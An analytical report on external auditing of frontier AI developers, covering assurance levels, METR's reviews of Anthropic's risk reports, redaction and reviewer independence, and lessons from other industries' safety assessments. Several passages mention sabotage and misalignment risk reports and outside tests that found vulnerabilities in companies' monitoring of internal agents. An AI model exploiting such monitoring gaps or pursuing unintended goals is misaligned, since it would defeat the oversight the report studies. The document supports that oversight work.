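Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports, given what the auditors could see and what they had to take on trust. The level applies to the audit, not the company, so auditors in a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | Taken on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible? (January 2026 estimate) |
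|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Yes, after early pilots |
| 2. Moderate | Months with one or more systems, safety documents, decision records and staff | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors | The company followed its release procedure for this model | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
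| 3. High | Years of access to all models, training records and decisions as staff make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that no wholly new evasion technique exists | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it wants to cheat | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

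At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate deception. They also have to trust much of what the company tells them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading, though that confidence was justified only if the answers were accurate.

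Hexham AI's June launch, which went ahead with two safety tests unfinished, shows how much the audit level matters. Auditors at the limited level would test the model, find nothing wrong with it, and probably accept Hexham's statement that every major release gets safety approval. At the moderate level, they would read approval records and interview staff. If they picked four of the eight major releases at random, they would have an even chance of including the June launch. At the high level, they would see Hexham making the launch decision. The very high level would add little, because Hexham's staff did not hide a model or forge a log.

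Brundage and colleagues estimate that limited assurance would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, moderate assurance $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are loose, but the largest developers could afford any of the levels. The harder problems are protecting secrets, agreeing on methods and, for the highest levels, inventing new verification tools. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

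### Why auditors should examine the company as well as the model

Auditors need to test models, because a company can have clear responsibilities and well-kept meeting minutes and still have a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed. But auditors who test only a model can misjudge the company even when their findings about the model are correct.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditors may examine the main product while researchers use an experimental model with wider permissions. The company may give the product a new tool the week after the test. Safeguards that work separately may fail once engineers combine them. A thief could also run a stolen model with no safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to the paper.

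The paper therefore recommends that auditors also examine computing hardware and governance. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. If a company can't account for its computing, it may not know what its staff are doing, or it may be misleading the auditors. Evidence about governance helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a test report deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the launch date.

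Nobody has a standard way to combine all this into one judgement of a company, and the paper calls for research to develop one. For now, reviewers can defend a finding about one system or one kind of risk more easily than a verdict on a whole developer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public record of external review comes from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through autonomous actions. METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on that report among the first audits at the limited level, although three of their paper's many authors work at METR. METR published a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and has since reviewed sections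 of Anthropic's company-wide risk reports.

METR's May 2026 review is the most instructive about process. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it.

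Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked staff about their use of the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The small sample matters because, if 10 percent of a company's staff believed that a model could do their work, a random sample of 20 would have a 12 percent chance of including none of them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate the work completely.

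METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about Anthropic's safety process, because the company had relied on an argument that did not justify its conclusion, and similar reasoning could lead to a wrong conclusion about a more dangerous model.

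METR also updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. By August Anthropic had made larger changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, along with changes to redaction and to the governance and review of the reports. According to coverage of the August report, the new threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, the danger METR had found missing in February. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic could have had its own reasons.

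METR then reviewed two sections of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that models pursue unintended goals in situations where they could do serious harm. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A few days later, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

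The other review appeared in November and returned to automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic had said those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR thinks they may already have.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to start monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. A late judgement that the company has reached the threshold could therefore delay these protections.

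### What access added

The November review drew on a much deeper investigation, which METR published on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks on it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing use, staff surveys, and internal documents on how far AI could do research by itself, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

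METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and 80,000 Hours gives its best guess as about 80 percent.

Outsiders would have struggled to establish this. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could believe that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual rate. The unreleased models' scores made that explanation much less plausible. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the reviewers didn't begin with their conclusion.

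The estimate does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about its threshold, because METR's range extends well below a doubling and the acceleration it measured in October may have been weaker in July. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's position is defensible if a company has to act only once it is confident that a model has crossed the threshold, but an early warning threshold is of little use unless the company acts while it is still unsure.

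The investigation had the months of work, internal records and interviews that moderate assurance requires, but it measured the speed of research, not whether staff followed release procedures. An investor who wants evidence about whether staff follow procedures would get more from two exercises that tested a control directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, but the results don't show which company has the better process because the systems tested were different. Each company could now give investors a dated list of the findings and show which ones it has fixed.

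### Who controls what readers see

METR's access has come with different publication terms each time.

| Work by METR in 2026 | What METR could see | What a company could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | The most capable internal models of four companies, and other non-public information | Its own non-public information, but it could not block the report |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
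| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data, and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October | Access broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture |

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR set out to cover several companies using a common procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval for what it could disclose from the report, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw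 a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether only four companies took part or a fifth left because it disliked METR's findings. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which would have been especially useful to an investor choosing between developers.

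Redaction caused more trouble in November, when METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the central estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who found the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also called for far more concrete evidence.

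Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a report on the dangers of rapid progress could speed it up. But both reasons favour the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

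Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted version of their reports and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report on Anthropic. Shareholders could start more simply by asking whether the board's safety and risk committee has read the unredacted version and what it did afterwards.

### From invitation to obligation

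Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is now at version 3.4. In version 3.0, a rewrite from February 2026, Anthropic said only that it would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Outsiders therefore have no deadline to enforce, and Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

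Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request an external review of the August risk report. It had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews came about through its dealings with the company, so a request from the Trust would be stronger evidence of independent oversight, particularly if the Trust also chose the reviewer.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished products. OpenAI pledged to do the same.

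CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This is much better than giving Anthropic a veto over publication, and the inclusion of safety practices is especially promising because most of METR's published reviews have focused on models and risk arguments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will divide its evaluators into three tiers, which differ in access and in whether they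 need permission to publish, so the term "independent evaluator" may cover quite different arrangements at the same company.

METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains nothing attributed to the embedded team. The assessment of research acceleration doesn't count, because McCandlish says that work began well before the pledge and is separate from it. OpenAI has said it will let third parties evaluate its models, and it gave the two testers of its monitoring access. But they had only three weeks with one system, which is far short of the continuing access OpenAI promised.

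Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR's access depends on company policy. Mother Jones describes the arrangement as far from the independence standards that apply to bank examiners.

Legislation could require developers to give outside reviewers access. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September commits companies to work with external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary. Mother Jones describes state audit requirements as slowly taking shape while Congress argues over its own. State measures to watch include Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. How useful the resulting audits are as evidence of sound process will depend on who selects the auditor, whether the audit covers unreleased models and internal decisions, and who receives the full findings. A law that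 left all of these choices to the developer would set a deadline for reviews but would not make them much more independent than they are now.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to do the audits themselves, but they want governments to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They say auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under voluntary review, a company that refuses may suffer no consequence.

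### Can reviewers be independent enough?

The developer usually chooses the reviewer and agrees the subject, so a favourable review may partly reflect those choices. A company could, for example, invite scrutiny only of its best-documented risk. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this, since the review covered automated research, a subject on which METR had already criticised it. Anthropic also let METR publish a disagreement two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. This is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism. But according to the same assessment, Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, which may have attracted as many investors as it put off.

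Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In his view, accounting rules would probably require METR to step aside. METR has ties to other developers too. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones, and an accounting firm would keep an employee in that position off OpenAI's audit.

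Money is less of a problem for METR. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But developers give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of that test more easily than the operational part, while the reverse may be true of commercial reviewers. Before relying on a commercial reviewer, an investor should ask who paid for the review and what other business the reviewer has with the developer.

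Gyges is right that METR could not force Anthropic to do anything. He is less persuasive if he means its work has no value, because METR has published conclusions that contradict Anthropic's, and a captured reviewer would have had little reason to do so. METR's reviews are better treated as expert opinion from a reviewer with known ties to Anthropic than as a regulator's ruling.

Replacing METR with reviewers who have no ties to developers would also be difficult, because people who understand frontier models well enough to review them have often worked in the same small field as the people they would review. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At the high level of assurance, they would require someone other than the developer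 to fund the audit. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest, but some would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

Even METR, the best-known reviewer, has only six people embedded at Anthropic, which has nearly 900 employees for each of them. The team can investigate a few important decisions thoroughly but can't watch everything, so readers need to know who decides what it examines.

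Developers raise a different objection, that outside access creates its own risks. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give a few trusted evaluators deep access. Brundage and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has published initial best practices for outside assessments. The security concern is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having reviewers use monitored computers and work on the developer's premises would reduce this danger, but it would also make it easier for the developer to observe them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments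 that the company can't watch or influence.

Even a good review soon goes out of date. METR's November judgement about risk applied to the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made roughly as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change. They want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor how products behave continuously.

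## Do assessments of process predict accidents?

People who rely on questionnaires, certificates, scorecards and outside reviews assume that a company with a better safety process will have fewer or smaller failures. Nobody has been able to test this on frontier AI developers, but other industries record enough injuries, software defects and data breaches for researchers to try. They mostly find that assessments of process predict failures, though weakly.

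### Safety climate and injuries

Safety climate is what employees think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it with surveys and correlate the answers with injury records. The correlation can range from -1 to 1, and a negative number means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries.

A 2009 meta-analysis combined 90 studies of workplace safety. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was -0.39 across groups of workers, such as teams or whole sites (13 samples, 421 groups), but only -0.14 across individual employees (27 samples, more than 27,000 people). An opinion shared by a whole team probably reflects the workplace more than one person's answers do, because those answers partly reflect temperament.

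Many of these studies counted injuries that happened before the survey, but an accident can change how employees see their employer. If a worker loses a finger in March and researchers survey the site in June, the poor climate they find may be a result of the accident rather than its cause. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separates prospective studies, which measure climate before injuries, from retrospective ones, which measure it afterwards. It also reports the results of Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis, which made the same distinction but mixed group and individual data.

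| Meta-analysis | What came first | Whose climate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beus and colleagues | Climate | Groups | -0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries | Groups | -0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries | Individuals | -0.16 |
| Clarke | Climate | Mixed | -0.33 |
| Clarke | Injuries | Mixed | -0.22 |

Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict group climate better than climate predicts injuries. The data do not firmly support this, because the samples are small, the margins of error overlap almost completely, and Clarke found the opposite. But both meta-analyses found that climate predicts later injuries to some extent, which is what matters to anyone using an assessment to predict accidents.

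A correlation of -0.24 is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 percent of workplaces with a worse-than-average climate would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 42 percent of the others. The estimate comes from only 11 samples, and the correlation varies so much between settings that climate may not predict injuries at all in some. The link also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because managers, equipment and the climate itself changed during that time.

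Injury records are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly for fear of discipline. If employees hide more injuries where the safety climate is poor, the link between climate and injuries is stronger than measured.

He et al. (2019), in *How Is Safety Climate Formed?*, call safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", but they cite the 2009 meta-analysis and Beus and colleagues, so this is not additional evidence. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) finds that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than researchers commonly assume.

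### Process maturity and software defects

Software maturity levels are closer to what an AI auditor would assess, because they describe an organisation's procedures rather than its employees' opinions. In a study published in 2000, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter examined 30 products from one large IT company. Products developed at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model had fewer defects. Reaching those levels took extra effort, but the company saved more effort than that because it had less faulty work to redo.

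This supports the idea that a better process leads to better products, but we can't tell from one company how well maturity levels distinguish between companies. The company's tools and staff may also have improved while its maturity level rose.

### Security ratings and breaches

Security ratings are the closest parallel to public AI scorecards, because the raters work from outside the company and don't need its cooperation. Firms such as Bitsight look for problems like outdated software and infected machines, then combine what they find into a score. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), companies use these scores in procurement, insurance and decisions about suppliers.

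In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' Bitsight ratings at the start of a year with the attacks they reported in insurance claims and notifications during that year. The study covered 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021, and 2.35 percent had an incident in a typical year. Companies rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have one as companies rated above 750. Companies rated between 700 and 750 were only 1.1 times as likely, so small differences between good scores meant very little.

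Bitsight published the study, which is a reason for caution, although the company never saw the broker's incident data. The lack of any reported adjustment for company size or industry is a more serious problem. Big companies attract more attackers and have more machines to misconfigure, so a rating might predict breaches partly because it reflects size.

Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, tested this on 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas, of which 3.29 percent had a breach over three years. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen company that had a breach as riskier than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing would get this right 50 percent of the time. A model that used only each company's industry and number of employees got 76.5 percent, and adding Bitsight's ratings raised this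 to 77.8 percent. The ratings added information, but far less than the Marsh McLennan figures might suggest. Adding data about suppliers helped somewhat more.

Even an accurate forecast produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) describes a model built on 258 features that anyone could measure from outside an organisation. The model flagged 90 percent of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest. Suppose an insurer used a model that accurate on 1,000 companies, of which 24 will have an incident this year. The model would correctly flag about 22 of them, along with about 98 companies that will have no incident, so fewer than one in five flagged companies would have an incident. The flags would still help the insurer decide which companies to investigate, but the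 insurer would be wrong to treat each flag as a finding against the company.

Researchers can also predict failures without measuring the quality of a process. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, estimate breach risk from the technologies visible on a company's website, such as shopping carts, advertising tools and chat widgets. They developed this method because many small companies rent cloud servers and have no network of their own to scan. Removing a chat widget is unlikely to make a company much more secure, even if companies with that widget have more breaches. A score based on such clues may stop predicting breaches once companies learn what it contains. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* proposes a tool that would estimate how much each repair would raise a company's score. A company could use it to choose useful repairs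 or to find the easiest way to raise its score without improving its security.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) linked externally visible weaknesses at nearly 37,000 organisations to infections by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. All the measurements came from 2015, so the study shows that weaknesses and infections occurred together, not that the weaknesses predicted later infections.

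### What Boeing's and Wirecard's assessors missed

Average results hide cases in which assessors approved a company shortly before it failed disastrously. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing eventually certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself.

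Both crashes began when false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know how widely it could now operate. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff about MCAS. The FAA therefore based part of its judgement on an outdated design, and it relied on Boeing to report such changes.

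In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, two years before the first crash, 39 percent of the employees representing the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Nobody has published the same figures for a manufacturer whose aircraft didn't crash, so it is hard to know whether 39 percent was high enough to predict an accident.

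Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Trustees in Asia supposedly held the money in bank accounts for Wirecard, and for several years EY reportedly accepted documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of checking directly with the bank. Journalists and short sellers had raised doubts long before the collapse, but the German financial regulator temporarily banned short selling of Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

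EY missed the fraud because the people it was checking could influence the evidence it used. Brundage and colleagues also blame auditors' dependence on large clients, and note that audits generally have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. An AI auditor looking for undisclosed training runs should therefore get computing records from the company that supplies the computing power, which would be harder for the developer to falsify than its own.

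### Uber's self-driving unit

The closest precedent for a fast-growing AI developer is probably Uber's self-driving unit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the immediate cause was the safety driver looking at her phone. It also blamed the company's inadequate safety culture.

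The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, which left nobody to notice when the driver stopped watching the road. The NTSB found that Uber rarely checked its drivers' behaviour, although cameras in the cars recorded them. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

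An investor could have discovered that the safety plan was missing by requesting one document. Inspecting the car would have been less useful, because the danger came from software, staffing and supervision combined. Arizona would not have discovered the problem, because it required little from companies testing such cars. The NTSB criticised the state for these weak requirements.

This case is limited evidence because investigators examined Uber's culture only after someone had died. Other companies may have tested cars with equally poor supervision and harmed nobody. To know how much a missing safety plan raises the risk, a researcher would have to assess many such companies before any accidents and then record which ones had them.

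### Do these results apply to AI developers?

The general direction of the results probably applies to AI too. Better process goes with fewer injuries, defects and breaches in very different kinds of work, and it would be odd if AI were an exception. The assessment failures at Boeing and Wirecard could probably happen here too, since they came from how the assessors got their information rather than from anything specific to aircraft or payments.

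The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to frontier AI developers, and there are too few of them to measure it. A researcher would need about 130 companies to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a correlation of -0.24 from luck, and the scorecards cover around a dozen. With 12 companies, only a correlation stronger than about -0.58 could be distinguished from luck, which is far stronger than the average correlations in the studies of safety climate.

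AI also changes faster than the technology in most of the industries these studies cover, so an assessment of an AI developer may lose its predictive value sooner than a factory's safety climate survey.

Researchers have no agreed count of AI incidents to test their assessments against. They might treat the July attack on Hugging Face as a single incident or count every agent that took part. A careful developer may also find and report more incidents than a careless one, so a simple comparison could make good process look harmful.

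The most important difference is the kind of accident. Studies of safety climate mostly count ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, and these counts can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005, and investigators found that managers had taken this as a sign that the whole plant was safe. Precautions against ordinary injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding handrails, had little effect on whether a tower would overfill with fuel. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce wrong answers and rude replies every year without getting better at preventing the theft of a dangerous model.

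### Why a safe year proves little

Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An investor who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either should be 50.2 percent confident that it is careful after one year without a disaster, and only 52 percent confident after ten.

A developer would need nearly 300 years without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its annual risk was below 1 in 100. Combining the records of 12 developers would shorten this to about 25 years, but only if all 12 had the same risk and it stayed constant, and by then their models would have little in common with today's.

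Raters could find out sooner whether their scores predict failures by testing them against failures that are more common than accidents. In January, a rater could publish each developer's score and define the events it expects the score to predict, such as outsiders breaking a safeguard within a week or staff skipping a required test. In December, an outside body with access to the developers' records could count those events at every developer and check whether the scores predicted them better than the number of employees did.

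## Which signs of weak process deserve belief?

Serious accidents are too rare to show which developers are careless, but unfinished tests, late reports and public resignations happen often enough for outsiders to notice and use as signals. A signal is an observable fact that is more likely when a developer's safety process is weak than when it is sound, or the reverse. A fact that is equally common in both cases doesn't help outsiders tell them apart, however alarming it sounds.

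A good signal is also hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a degree can help employers pick out able workers even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn one. Similarly, a developer that stops a release whenever a test fails gives up money each time, and a careless developer would give up more because its models fail more often. A web page about safety is a weaker signal because any developer can write one in an afternoon.

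The source must also know the facts firsthand. A tester knows whether the tests finished before launch, while a researcher in another department may only have heard about it from colleagues.

### How far should a signal change an investor's mind?

The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more likely it is to appear at a developer with a weak safety process than at one with a sound process. In an invented example, 30 of 100 developers have a weak process. Over the past year, 60 percent of those 30 and 20 percent of the other 70 launched a model before finishing its safety tests, so the likelihood ratio is 3. An investor who learns that a developer did this should raise the probability that its process is weak from 30 to 56 percent.

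An apparent sign of weak process can also be evidence of a sound one. Suppose 30 percent of sound developers disclosed a safety incident last year but only 20 percent of weak ones did, because the weak ones missed their incidents or kept quiet about them. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and a disclosed incident should lower the investor's estimate of the probability that a developer is weak to 22 percent.

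| What the investor learns | Weak developers (of 30) | Sound developers (of 70) | Chance that process is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| It launched with tests unfinished | 18 | 14 | 18 in 32, or 56% |
| It disclosed an incident | 6 | 21 | 6 in 27, or 22% |

The second result concerns disclosure alone, so it does not mean that incidents are good news. An investor who knows what caused an incident and how the company responded can judge much more accurately than by relying on this average.

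The resulting probability depends on the starting estimate. If only 10 percent of developers had a weak process, the unfinished tests would raise the probability to 25 percent, not 56. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise it from 30 percent to 79. But a rushed launch can easily cause both unfinished tests and a late system card, so an investor who treats these as independent will be far too confident.

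An investor can also learn from the absence of a warning sign. In the example, a developer that finished all its tests has an 18 percent chance of being weak. The absence is informative only if the investor would have found out about unfinished tests, and outsiders often would not.

Nobody has measured these frequencies at real developers, so any ratio an investor uses will be a guess. Writing the guess down is still useful, because two people who disagree about a developer may find that they agree on what it did and differ only on how often careful companies do the same.

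### Strong, moderate and poor signs

The ranking below rests on reasoning about who would show each sign and why, since no one has tested it against outcomes.

| Sign | Strength | Reason | What could explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cut short to meet a launch date | Strong | Testers know the facts, and a sound process exists largely to prevent this | The update was minor, or better tools made the tests faster |
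| No system card, despite a promise to publish one | Strong | Anyone can check it, and a developer that ran the tests could publish the results cheaply | The promise did not cover that model |
| System card late | Moderate | The company may have launched before it finished the analysis | A short delay in editing |
| Senior safety post vacant while releases continue | Moderate | Perhaps nobody has the authority to refuse | A deputy has full authority, or the search is recent |
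| Refusal of outside access | Moderate | The company may expect bad findings | A security concern, or another reviewer already has access |
| High safety headcount | Poor as a sign of strength | The company decides who counts, and the staff may have no power over releases | |
| Mission statement | Poor as a sign of strength | Every developer can afford one | |

Shortened testing should rank as the top sign of weak process only when the testers confirm it. A company's own figure for days of testing is easier to manipulate, because ten days with two testers can look better than five days with twenty. Investors should find out which tests the company planned and which it finished.

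A missing system card may reflect how a company defines the models that need one. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Either decision could be reasonable. An investor should worry more if a company's definition repeatedly excludes the models it is in a hurry to release.

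Publishing a system card on time is a mildly favourable sign, and correcting it afterwards can be a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day the model launched, and its change log lists revisions six days later. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to add this, although people who chose the model on launch day would have benefited from seeing it then.

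High scores on a company's own alignment tests are weaker evidence than they look. A LessWrong post, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. The post argues that a company should claim only that its model did better on the tests, if that is what it means.

When a company has no head of safety, it matters how long the post has been vacant and what the company did in the meantime. A search for a good candidate can easily take four months. But if the company filled its senior sales jobs in one month and launched three models while the safety job was vacant, the vacancy starts to look deliberate.

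It is often hard to establish that a developer refused access. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not receive access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This could mean that Anthropic refused, that it offered terms the institute rejected, or that the two sides ran out of time. A government spokesperson said only that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Before treating this as a refusal, an investor would want to know whether the institute asked for access and what reason Anthropic gave for not providing it.

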